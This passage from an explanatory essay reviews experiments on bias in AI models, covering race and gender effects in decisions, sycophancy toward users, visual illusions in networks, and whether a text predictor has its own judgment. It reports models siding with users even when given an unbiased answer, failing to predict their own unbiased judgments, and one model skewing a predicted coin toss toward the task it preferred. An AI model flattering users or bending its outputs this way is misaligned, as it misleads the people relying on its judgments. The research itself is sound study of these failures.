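At a logit of 0, the two answers are equally likely, and each additional logit multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.7. Including race and gender moved the answer by an average of 1.34 logits in Qwen and 3.85 in GPT-4.1, in either direction. An upward shift of 1.34 logits raises a 50% chance of "yes" to 79%, and a shift of 3.85 raises it to 98%. But if a model starts at a logit of 8, where it is almost certain to answer "yes", neither shift would change the decision. The averages therefore do not show how many people would have received a different decision.

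Some of the movement may also be unrelated to race or gender. Adding any detail to a prompt, or replacing "they" with "she", can change the answer. A version that added an irrelevant detail, such as that the applicant is left-handed, would show how large this effect is. Christian and Mazor do have separate evidence of bias, because knowing the person's race and gender significantly improved their predictions of the models' answers. Both models favored Black people, and Qwen also favored women.

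This design can measure bias in a single decision. A model can judge a loan application, then judge it again without the applicant's race in a new conversation, where it has no memory of the first judgment, whereas a loan officer cannot be made to forget the application. If the model's answer changes reliably when only the race changes, race affected the process that produced the answer, whatever reasons the model gives.

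### Failing to predict an unbiased answer

Christian and Mazor also asked the models what they would have decided if they had not known the person's race or gender. To answer, a model has to predict its own behavior, and its decision in the blinded version is the correct answer. The table shows the average distance from the blinded answer, in logits, under different instructions.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
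|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what you would have decided without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted version, shown after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Asking the models what they would have decided without the biasing information moved both further from their blinded answers than giving no instruction did. A model that could predict its own unbiased judgment would have given answers close to its blinded ones. In a scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 favored men by 0.67 logits, but it favored women by 1.95 logits when asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's gender.

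The instructions reduced some differences between groups, and after the redacted version no significant difference remained. But the answers were still far from the blinded ones, partly because the models had become either more or less likely to say "yes" to everyone. A model that treats groups equally has therefore not necessarily recovered the judgment it would have made without the information.

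The wording may exaggerate the failure. Asking a hypothetical question could make a model more certain without changing its decision, and a rise from 95% to 99.99% certainty is a shift of more than 6 logits. Mentioning race and gender in the instructions also hints that the test is about discrimination, which could push the model to overcorrect. Giving the same instructions with the blinded version would show how much the instructions alone change the answers.

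Models in *Strangers to Themselves* also seemed to lack self-knowledge. They gave generic self-descriptions that fit other models about as well. These descriptions were stable when the models were asked again, so random variation does not explain the failure. Training may help. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own answers, and the training carried over to judging whether removing a hint would change their answer.

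### Taking the user's side

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with its user too readily. Because a model may also agree when the user is right, *THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines sycophancy as a change in the model's answer caused by the user stating a belief.

Christian and Mazor tested for sycophancy with 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about when to clean up after cooking. Each prompt contained both parties' accounts of the same facts, with one labeled as the user's side and the other as the opponent's. Swapping the labels changed support for a given party by an average of 16.1 logits in Qwen and 9.3 in GPT-4.1. These figures measure the distance between two versions that favor opposite parties, while those for race and gender measure the distance from a blinded version, so the two sets are not directly comparable.

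Qwen favored the user in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 favored the user in most disputes but the opponent in some. An average can hide such cases because a bias toward one user cancels a bias against another. When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic, it overcorrected and favored the opponent by an average of 5.9 logits.

### Overriding a blinded copy

A model that cannot predict its unbiased answer can still obtain it from a *blinded copy*, a new run of the same model that receives the prompt without the biasing information. Christian and Mazor gave the models a tool for consulting such copies, but the models did not use it reliably, so for the main test the researchers supplied the copy's decision themselves. In the decisions involving race and gender, both models mostly accepted it, which brought their answers closer to the blinded ones than with no instruction.

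In the disputes, the copy saw random letters in place of the labels that identified the user. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's decision 83% of the time when the decision favored the user and 76% when it did not. Qwen's rates were 94% and 89%. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, because they sided with the user despite having the unbiased answer.

Having the unbiased answer did not always prevent the bias, but this does not show that the models intended to favor the user, because the labels were still in the conversation and could have affected how much weight the model gave to the copy's decision. GPT-4.1 also rejected 17% of the decisions that favored the user. Sycophancy cannot explain those rejections, so only the seven-percentage-point gap between the two rejection rates is evidence of it.

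### How the user affects the answer

Removing the label shows that it affected the answer, but not how. The model may predict that the user wants agreement. It may imitate people, who often support whoever asks them for advice. Or it may treat anything the user states as evidence. The model represents the user in the first case and people in general in the second, but it can treat a statement as evidence without representing either.

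Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tried to separate these possibilities with factual questions. To questions that GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had answered correctly, they added a claim that supported a wrong answer. The models often adopted the wrong answer even when the claim came from someone other than the user. An unsupported claim from the user had more influence than the same claim from an unspecified third party, but much less than one from an apparently credible source, such as an expert. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer followed the source more often than the user.

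Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would. If the models were trying to please the user, they should have been less sycophantic when the user could not see the answer, but the user's claim had about the same effect in both cases. The researchers also used a points game in which the best choice depended on who would see the response, to check that the models understood and could use this information.

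The experiment is strong evidence that claims in a prompt influence models regardless of who makes them. It is weaker evidence that approval plays no part. In both conditions, the researchers told the models that only factual correctness would affect their score, which may have removed any reason to please the user even when the user was watching. Training may also have given models a habit of agreeing that persists when there is nobody to please.

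Shapira and colleagues then identified 1,000 parameters that contributed to sycophantic answers in each of two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell, while performance on general tasks stayed close to normal. But the models also became less likely to accept information from reliable sources, even when it was correct. At least part of what produces factual sycophancy is therefore not specific to the user.

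A model of the user seems more important when someone wants a verdict on their own behavior. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked models to describe what such users were looking for. "Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the answers. They then trained simple programs to find the patterns of internal activity in two Llama models that corresponded to these assumptions. Strengthening the patterns for assumptions such as the user wanting validation or emotional support made the models' replies more validating, and weakening them made the replies less validating. The effects on factual questions were weaker and less consistent.

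This is causal evidence, though Cheng and colleagues caution that the patterns may capture related features of language instead of the assumptions themselves. Unexpectedly, strengthening the pattern for the assumption that a user wants objectivity made the models' answers more evasive.

The models may have learned from conversations between people what someone asking for advice usually wants, and assumed the same of users. Cheng and colleagues showed people statements that implicitly asked for validation. When people treated the statements as addressed to another person, 94% of responses named emotional support or reassurance as the main thing sought, compared with 58% when they imagined addressing an AI system. The models' assumptions about users were closer to the pattern for conversations between people, which is consistent with this explanation.

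Most of Christian and Mazor's disputes have no factual answer about who is right, so they may resemble these requests for validation more than they resemble factual questions. An experimenter could test this by labeling one side as a friend's instead of the user's, or by stating that the user wants the decision a neutral judge would give. If the model is only giving the user's account extra weight as evidence, stating what the user wants should make little difference.

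The tests for race and gender bias lack a measurement of what the model predicts people would do. An experimenter could ask the model what a typical loan officer would decide, with and without the applicant's race, and check whether race changes that prediction as much as it changes the model's own decision. As with the gambles, a difference between the two effects would show that the model's decision is not simply a prediction of what people would do.

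## Changing what the system was trained on

A network that was never trained on people's reports of an illusion cannot repeat those reports or have learned to predict them, so if it still makes the same error people make, the error must have another source. Rewording questions or redrawing figures cannot provide evidence this clear about a language model, because its training text is full of such reports. The first tests of this kind used networks that process only images.

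### Illusory motion in a video predictor

In *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018) trained PredNet, a network that learns to predict the next frame of a video. The training data was about 530,000 frames from cameras that five visitors to Disney World wore on their caps. The frames had no labels or captions, so the network could learn only how a scene changes as someone moves through it.

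The researchers then gave the network 20 identical copies of the rotating snakes figure and had it predict the next frames. A perfect prediction would have been more identical copies. They measured the *optical flow* between the first two predicted frames, which estimates how far and in which direction each part of a picture moved. The ring had turned slightly in the direction people see it turn. The network predicted almost no rotation for a control figure that had the same shapes and colors in an order that produces no illusion in people.

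The match with human vision was incomplete even then. In a figure with four rings, the network's output showed all four turning at once, each in the right direction, but people do not see a ring turn while they attend to it. *Sample Weight Models for Predictive Coding Deep Neural Network*, a note published with the trained network, also reports a bug that made the training video repeat frames.

In *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023) got the same rotation from a corrected version. They then trained ten more networks with the same design on the same video, changing only the random starting values. Four predicted rotation in the human direction, one predicted the opposite, and five predicted little or no rotation. If the direction were random in each of the five networks that predicted rotation, at least four would match the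 human direction about 19% of the time. For a related figure, four networks predicted rotation one way and four the other. None predicted rotation for a gray version of the snakes, which people do see rotate, and neither did ten networks trained on gray video.

Learning to predict video can therefore produce this illusion without any human reports, but not reliably. The training procedure may also contribute to the illusion. In 2018, the network trained on one long video without resetting its memory. Kojima, Suzuki and Yamashita (2026), in *Perceptual distortions in PredNet and quantification of top-down/bottom-up flow*, found that networks trained this way could keep producing blurred or discolored predictions, and that regular resets mostly prevented this. Uneven blurring can shift the apparent position of edges, which an optical flow program could register as movement.

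Other networks that process motion have mostly failed to show human illusions. *Rotating Snakes Illusion Reveals Limitations of Visual-Motion Models in Explaining Human Vision* (Rosario, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, nearly all of which detected real rotation. None reproduced the continuous illusory rotation that people see, though one predicted it in parts of the gray figure. *Video DNNs do not see motion illusions* (Maechler and Soni, 2025) used a patch that travels in one direction while its texture moves in another, which makes people misjudge the patch's path. The networks' internal activity matched the physical path at every stage of processing.

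### Shifts in brightness and color

Brightness illusions appear in much simpler networks. Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2018), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions*, trained small networks to remove noise from photographs, sharpen blurred ones or correct for the color of the lighting. The first two tasks used 50,000 photographs, and the third used about 6,900. The researchers then ran five classic illusions through each network. In four of these, identical patches look different because of their surroundings, and the researchers checked whether the patches also differed in the network's output. With gray versions of the figures, the noise-removing network made the patches differ in the same direction as they do for human viewers in all four illusions, while the other two networks reversed one.

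This measurement assumes that a network's output shows how the patch "looks" to it. Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019) avoided this assumption in a follow-up, *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks*. They searched for the color that produced the same network response on a neutral background as the patch did on a colored one. When people do this task by adjusting a color until it matches, their matches show that a colored background shifts the patch's apparent color away from the background color, but in the small networks the matching color shifted toward the background color.

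The same networks had agreed with people in about 80% of the simpler comparisons. A network can thus have an illusion of its own that looks human in simple comparisons but not when measured the way psychologists measure people. The illusions also nearly vanished in a 17-layer network that was much better at removing noise, apparently because it changed clean images so little.

Diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise, give a closer match. In *The Art of Deception*, Gomez-Villa, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran one in reverse, turning illusion images into noise step by step, and measured the patches partway through. After ten steps, the patches had shifted in the direction people perceive in 90% to 100% of the images from three collections of color illusions. The researchers also used a diffusion model to design new pictures containing identical patches. Fifteen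 people called the patches different in 64% of cases, compared with 13% for control pictures.

Diffusion models of this kind learn from captioned images, so their training data excludes human descriptions less completely than PredNet's does. But captions rarely mention small differences in a patch's shade, and the researchers measured the patches directly instead of asking the model about them.

A stronger design changes the training goal but keeps the same type of network. Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored, Not Graded*, describe an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues on judging the slant of a dotted surface, which people underestimate by almost half. Networks trained only to reconstruct the images encoded slant with errors like people's, while networks trained on the correct slants did not. Neither group was trained on human judgments, so the bias must have come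 from the training goal.

### From the encoder to the answer

These results show that some errors can arise without imitation, but they don't establish that a vision-language model's errors do. Its image encoder might have the same distortion, but the language model that receives the encoder's output could correct the distortion, ignore it or replace it with something learned from text. Two experiments from 2026 found mismatches between what a model's encoder represented and what the model answered.

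When Zhang and colleagues asked vision-language models to estimate slant, the answers clustered at a few values, such as 0 and 45 degrees, whatever the picture showed. But in the four models whose encoders they examined, the encoder's activity closely tracked the slant. The models had lost the information somewhere between the encoder and the answer, so we cannot tell from their answers whether their encoders share the human bias.

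The other experiment came from the group that had tested PredNet on the rotating snakes. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, 2026) used a little-known figure in which a short line slopes up toward a column of 11 dots. The line would hit the top dot if extended, but 131 people judged, on average, that it would hit between the fourth and fifth dots, and only six chose correctly. Five vision-language models, including GPT-5.5 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also answered too low, choosing the top dot in only 2 of 299 trials. Separately, four models never named the figure in 80 attempts, so the models are unlikely to have been repeating a stock answer about this illusion.

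The researchers then examined Qwen2.5-VL-32B. A simple decoder could recover the line's angle from the encoder's activity to within about two degrees, and the correct dot to within one dot, but the model's own answers were off by more than four dots. To find where the error arose, the researchers used a *logit lens*, which estimates the answer the model would give if processing stopped at a given layer. The correct answer, "1", ranked highest in the middle layers of the language model. In the late layers, answers around "5" replaced it, but only when the reply began as a judgment about where the line would go.

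Watanabe and colleagues suggest that the language model had learned a general pattern in how people report what they see and applied it to an unfamiliar figure. If so, the model gives the same answer as people do, although its encoder has no such distortion.

The models may simply be picking a dot near the middle when unsure. This would look like the bias because the correct dot is at the end of the column, so every possible mistake is in the human direction. The researchers tested the models' answers on only one picture and recommend using figures in which the correct dot is in the middle. Such figures would also show whether the "1" in the middle layers came from the line. If it did, the leading answer should change with the picture.

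A more direct test would change what the encoder passes on. For the figures in Watanabe's instruction ladder, an experimenter could alter the encoder's activity to represent a longer or shorter line and check whether the answer changed accordingly.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

A language model has to learn from human text, but researchers can change one stage of its training at a time, either *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict text, or *fine-tuning*, which teaches it to follow instructions. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested which stage does more to shape 32 biases. They scored each bias from −1 to 1 by comparing a model's answers with and without the biasing information.

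They first fine-tuned each model three times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which affects things like the order of the examples. Individual scores varied somewhat, but the averages correlated with those of the original fine-tuned models, at 0.49 for OLMo-7B and 0.59 for T5-11B.

The researchers then swapped the data, a method they call *cross-tuning*. OLMo's developers had fine-tuned it on a dataset called Tulu-2, and T5's had used one called Flan. Itzhak and colleagues trained each model on both, again with three seeds. They treated a model's 32 scores as a point in space and asked whether the points clustered by pretrained model or by fine-tuning data. If a is a point's average distance to the others in its group and b is its average distance to the other group, its *silhouette score* is

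s = (b − a) ÷ max(a, b).

A score near 1 means well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means almost no separation.

| Models grouped by | Distance within groups | Distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| Fine-tuning data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| Random assignment | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

The pattern of biases followed the pretrained model more than the fine-tuning data. But 0.104 is a low score, so models with the same pretraining still differed considerably. The fine-tuning data also had a small but statistically significant effect when the researchers used scores for individual scenarios instead of averages for each bias.

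Pretraining also seems to affect biases that are barely visible before fine-tuning. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03 after pretraining. After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. Swapping the fine-tuning data did not reverse the direction of the bias in most of the models, so the direction depended mainly on the pretrained model.

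OLMo and T5 differ in size and design as well as in pretraining text, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Itzhak and colleagues also used a less compute-intensive form of fine-tuning that may leave more of the pretrained model intact, but they found the same pattern in fully fine-tuned versions of two other models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

### Biased judgments or descriptions of them

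Tracing a bias to pretraining does not show whether the model learned it from biased judgments or from descriptions of them, because the pretraining text contains both and cross-tuning does not change that text.

To separate them, researchers could pretrain models with the same design, starting values and amount of text, but replace one or both kinds of material with unrelated writing. The table shows where the bias should appear.

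| Source of the bias | All text | No descriptions | No biased judgments | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased judgments | bias | bias | none | none |
| Descriptions | bias | none | bias | none |
| Either one is enough | bias | bias | bias | none |
| Both are necessary | bias | none | none | none |
| Something else in training | bias | bias | bias | bias |

Each model should also predict what people would choose. If removing the descriptions made those predictions worse but left the model's own choices just as biased, the choices would be unlikely to come from the same knowledge as the predictions.

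Itzhak and colleagues call pretraining on different collections of text "costly and unrealistic" for their purposes. Using small models would reduce the cost, but sorting the text would still be difficult. A filter could find many descriptions of biases by their vocabulary, though it would miss informal ones. Biased judgments are harder to find because a single answer often gives no sign of bias. A framing effect, for instance, exists only in the difference between people's answers to two wordings.

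Adding an invented bias would be easier than removing a real one. For example, people in a fictional country might guess that objects with longer names are heavier. One copy of a model could train on thousands of everyday conversations containing such guesses, and another on articles describing the tendency without examples. Both would then estimate the weights of new objects. Reports of human behavior in a prompt can shift a model's choices, and this experiment would test whether training on such reports has a similar effect. It would show which kinds of text can produce a bias, but not which kind produced the biases models already have.

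If a model trained without any descriptions of a bias still showed it, the bias could come from predicting people. The remaining text would contain people's biased judgments, and a model can learn from those what people tend to say without reading that the judgments are errors.

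## Whether a text predictor has a judgment of its own

Most of these experiments assume that a model has its own judgment, which a bias could distort and which may differ from its prediction of what people would judge. A skeptic can reply that developers trained the model to predict human writing, so whatever it outputs is a prediction of what some writer would say. The model would then have no judgment of its own to be biased, only more or less accurate predictions of people. On this view, a model that calls one disc in the Ebbinghaus illusion bigger is predicting what a viewer would say, and if it calls the discs equal, it is predicting what a textbook would say.

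### Role-play and simulation

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) defends a similar view, that a chatbot plays a character. The prompt introduces a helpful assistant, and the model continues the text with what such an assistant would plausibly say.

They refine this with a second metaphor, from a 2022 online essay. The model, together with the procedure that picks each word, is a *simulator*, and the characters it can produce are *simulacra*. Many characters fit the conversation so far, and the simulator does not select one in advance. Each new word rules some of them out. For example, in a game of 20 questions, a person picks an object and answers accordingly, but a chatbot only has to keep its answers consistent with each other. If the user asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also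 fits the earlier answers.

According to Shanahan and colleagues, a character can have beliefs as a fictional person does, but the simulator has no beliefs and no "true authentic voice". They imagine a chatbot whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup and which names France as champion. In their view, the chatbot is playing a knowledgeable person from 2018 and does not literally believe the answer. By the same reasoning, a wrong answer about the Ebbinghaus discs would be an accurate portrayal of someone who misjudges their sizes.

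The comparison with 20 questions is limited because nothing in that game determines what the object is, whereas a picture of two discs stays in the prompt and a model can compare their sizes every time it answers. Shanahan and colleagues also accept that wrong answers can arise in different ways. If a chatbot is making something up, its answers should vary widely when the user regenerates them, but an error stored in the model should produce much the same answer each time. Being subject to a bias likewise depends on how a model produces its answers, whether or not it has beliefs.

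### What later training changes

Shanahan and colleagues write about models trained only to predict text, and warn that the distinction between simulator and simulacra may break down after further training. Fine-tuning rewards answers that the developers prefer, even if few writers would have given them.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that this later training mainly refines one character, which they call the Assistant. Users talk to this character by default, though some conversations, such as emotional ones, can pull the model away from it. A researcher who asks "Which would you choose?" is therefore asking about the Assistant, rather than about someone else, as in "Which would people choose?"

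An experiment by Marks and colleagues also casts doubt on the claim that every output is a prediction of what a writer would say. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to choose the model's next task. Heads meant a probability problem, which the model tends to prefer, and tails meant a request for help poisoning a water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue the user's text. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, including some that swapped the two sides of the coin, it favored whichever result led to the task it preferred. Before fine-tuning, the same model usually gave the two results roughly equal chances.

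A good predictor of coin tosses would have stayed near 50%, so fine-tuning had given the model a preference that distorted its prediction of someone else's words. The skeptic could reply that the model was predicting an unusual writer who reports only convenient coin tosses. But if any output counts as a prediction of some writer, no output could count against the skeptic's claim. Marks and colleagues consider a related idea, that fine-tuning only gives the model evidence about which character to predict, and judge it somewhat too strong.

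### What prediction requires

Even without fine-tuning, training a model to predict text does not determine how it makes its predictions. Marks and colleagues give the example of a text that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. To continue it reliably, a model has to know how to multiply. Its answer, 9,716, is then both a prediction of what a careful writer would put and the result of a calculation. The same training goal can also lead to different processes, since only four of the ten PredNet networks trained on the same video predicted the rotating snakes illusion in the direction humans see.

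Marks and colleagues also compare a model's errors to a mistake in a story. If a character says that water boils at 50°C, the author may be modeling an error by making the character wrong on purpose, or may be making an error by believing the claim too. Marks and colleagues think that a model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" is probably making an error rather than modeling one.

If a competent chemist in the same story also gives 50°C, a reader can infer that the author is probably mistaken. An experimenter could similarly ask a model to answer both as a casual viewer and as someone measuring the discs with a ruler. If only the viewer gets the sizes wrong, the model can compare the discs correctly and is portraying a mistake. If both get them wrong, and the model can tell the discs apart without the rings, its own comparison may be distorted.

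### Predicting others by using one's own judgment

Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about how people predict each other. According to *theory theory*, people rely on a largely unconscious body of knowledge about how minds work, such as the rule that people usually do what they believe will get them what they want. According to *simulation theory*, which Robert Gordon and Jane Heal proposed in 1986 and Alvin Goldman developed, people imagine having the other person's beliefs and desires, run their own decision-making on these, and attribute the result to the other person. Stich and Nichols (1992), in *Folk Psychology*, compare the two methods to those of an engineer, who can predict how a plane will fly by calculating from aerodynamic theory or by testing a model in a wind tunnel.

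Simulation theory suggests that a model might predict people's choices by making its own judgment and assuming that they would agree. The skeptic, who holds that the model makes judgments by predicting people, overlooks this possibility. Liu and colleagues found that models' own choices were nearly identical to the choices they predicted people would make, which would fit either explanation.

The two theories make different predictions about biases that people do not know they have. A person who simulates others uses their own mental processes to do it, so they should reproduce a bias even if they are unaware of it, while a person who relies on a theory should miss any bias the theory leaves out. Stich and Nichols cite an experiment in which shoppers rated identical garments and strongly favored those on the right, though almost all denied that position had affected them. Most people who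 hear about the setup do not expect this result, which suggests that they are using an incomplete theory.

Simulation theorists replied that a short description of an experiment may not lead people to imagine the right beliefs and desires. Nichols, Stich and colleagues tried to meet this objection in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*. They gave 30 people a ticket for a $30 lottery and later asked what price they would sell it back for. People who had chosen their ticket from three asked for $6.29 on average, compared with $1.60 for people who had been given one without a choice. Another 77 people watched a video of someone going through one of the two procedures and predicted that person's price. After the researchers excluded predictions above $15, the averages were $4.62 and $3.47, which did not differ significantly.

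Nichols and colleagues concluded that the observers were not simulating, because they came from the same population as the participants and had seen everything that happened. But each group of participants had only 15 people, and *Choice or No Choice* (1995) reports four experiments that did not reproduce the price difference under the same conditions. If choosing a ticket has no reliable effect on its price, observers who predict no effect have not made a mistake.

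The observers also predicted which sentences the person in the video would call grammatical, and got 84% right. They may well have done this by asking themselves whether each sentence sounded right. People could therefore use simulation for some predictions and a theory for others, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) describes such a mixture as the consensus view. Heal would limit simulation to rational thought, which would make it least useful for predicting biases. Stich and Nichols call that limit unprincipled in *Cognitive penetrability, rationality and restricted simulation*.

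The objection about imagining the wrong situation is weaker for language models, because an experimenter can give a model the same text that human participants read. But a model's correct prediction is harder to interpret. A person who correctly predicts an obscure bias without having heard of it is probably simulating, whereas a model may have learned the pattern from thousands of biased judgments in its training text, even if nobody ever described the bias.

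### Changing one answer without the other

One reply to the skeptic is to treat a model's own judgment and its prediction of people's answers as distinct to the extent that each can change without the other. This avoids the question of whether the model really judges anything. New information about people should change the model's prediction but not its own judgment. If the model is taught the correct answer, its judgment should change, but it should still predict the same answers from people who have not learned the correct one.

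A model's own judgment may be only partly separate from its predictions about people. Suppose a report about loss-averse people raises the share of bets a model expects them to reject by 40 percentage points, and the share it rejects itself by 8. The report's effect on the model's choices is then 20% (8 ÷ 40) of its effect on the prediction. A result of 0% would mean that the report didn't affect the model's judgment, and 100% would mean that judgment and prediction changed by the same amount. GPT-4o's bets shifted after it read such reports, and the coin experiment shows an influence in the other direction, from a model's preferences to its predictions. Comparing a model with a blinded copy measures only changes in its judgment.

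Two processes can be distinct even if they always give the same answers. Heal imagined a mind with one mechanism for real decisions and another for imagined ones, both following the same principles. Nobody could tell the mechanisms apart by their decisions until something changed one of them.

Independence is not enough. A model can predict a cautious banker and a reckless gambler, and new information about one need not change its prediction of the other, but neither prediction is the model's own judgment. The judgment that matters is the one that determines what the model does when nobody has given it a role, such as which loan applications it approves. The skeptic may call this the Assistant's judgment, but then the Assistant is subject to the bias, and the same applicants are still refused loans. Shanahan and colleagues similarly argue that when a chatbot can send email or use a bank account,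 and its actions have real effects, the difference between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot".

### A model that always asks what people would say

A harder case is a model that answers every question, even questions about its own judgment, by predicting what a typical person would say. When given the Ebbinghaus figure, it answers that the disc among the small circles is bigger.

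Arguably, this model is subject to human biases because it has no other way of judging. If an experimenter swaps the rings, its answer changes even though the discs stay the same. People also replace one question with another when they use heuristics, such as judging how far away something is by how sharp it looks, and the resulting errors still count as their own.

On the other hand, the model may have correctly used the rings as good evidence of what people will say, without the rings distorting anything. In that case, its answer would also depend on facts unrelated to the picture. If it learned that the typical person in question was a radiologist, it should become less likely to give the illusion answer, because radiologists are less susceptible to the illusion. Learning this about radiologists does not stop a person who sees the illusion from seeing it.

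Whether a text predictor has a judgment of its own depends on how it makes its predictions. Consider an illusion in which rings around discs change how large the discs look. If the model compares the discs as people do, and the rings shift its estimate of their sizes, it is subject to the illusion and uses it to predict people. If it measures the discs accurately and then applies a rule about what people say, it is answering the wrong question, that of what people would say about the discs. Qwen2.5-VL-32B may have done something similar with the Watanabe illusion, since the correct dot ranked highest in its middle layers before a more human answer replaced it. Such a model already has the correct information, so it might need only a clearer question or training to report what it measures.

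Current assistants do not answer every question by predicting what a typical person would say. Asked for 347 × 28, a typical person without a calculator might guess or give up, and a model that predicted this response would not answer 9,716. An assistant could still rely on such predictions for some subjects, such as how pictures look.

### Perfect imitators

The model that measures the discs would give the same answers as the one that is subject to the illusion if its rule about people were accurate enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which most people picture a yellow banana by reusing the part of the mind that sees, but an imaginary character, Rosanna-the-Super-Reasoner, produces the same image by reasoning from her detailed knowledge of vision. Likewise, on every item an experimenter could test, a perfect imitator of human biases would give the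 same answer as a system that has them, so the experimenter could never distinguish the two by their answers.

Behavioral tests can therefore exclude only imitators who lack some specified knowledge. Most of Orne's simulators did not know that a hypnotized person would report seeing the same man in two places, so they failed his test. An actor who had read Orne's paper could have passed it.

To test a model, an experimenter could draw ten new figures, measure which way each one misleads people, and keep the results unpublished. An imitator that guessed between two directions would match people on all ten with a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. A model that matched them all would almost certainly not be guessing, but it might be applying a general rule, such as that things look bigger next to smaller things. Figures that break the rule would exclude an imitator that relied on the rule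 alone, but not one that had also learned the exceptions.

The more a model would have to know to imitate people, the less plausible imitation becomes as an explanation. To match the strength of many unfamiliar illusions, it would need a very detailed model of human vision. The easiest way to get one might be to process images as people do, which would make it subject to the illusions too. A decoder like the one *MindSet* proposes could provide evidence that is missing from the model's answers by reading its internal estimate of the discs' sizes. In an imitator that measures the discs, that estimate would stay accurate and a later step would change the answer.
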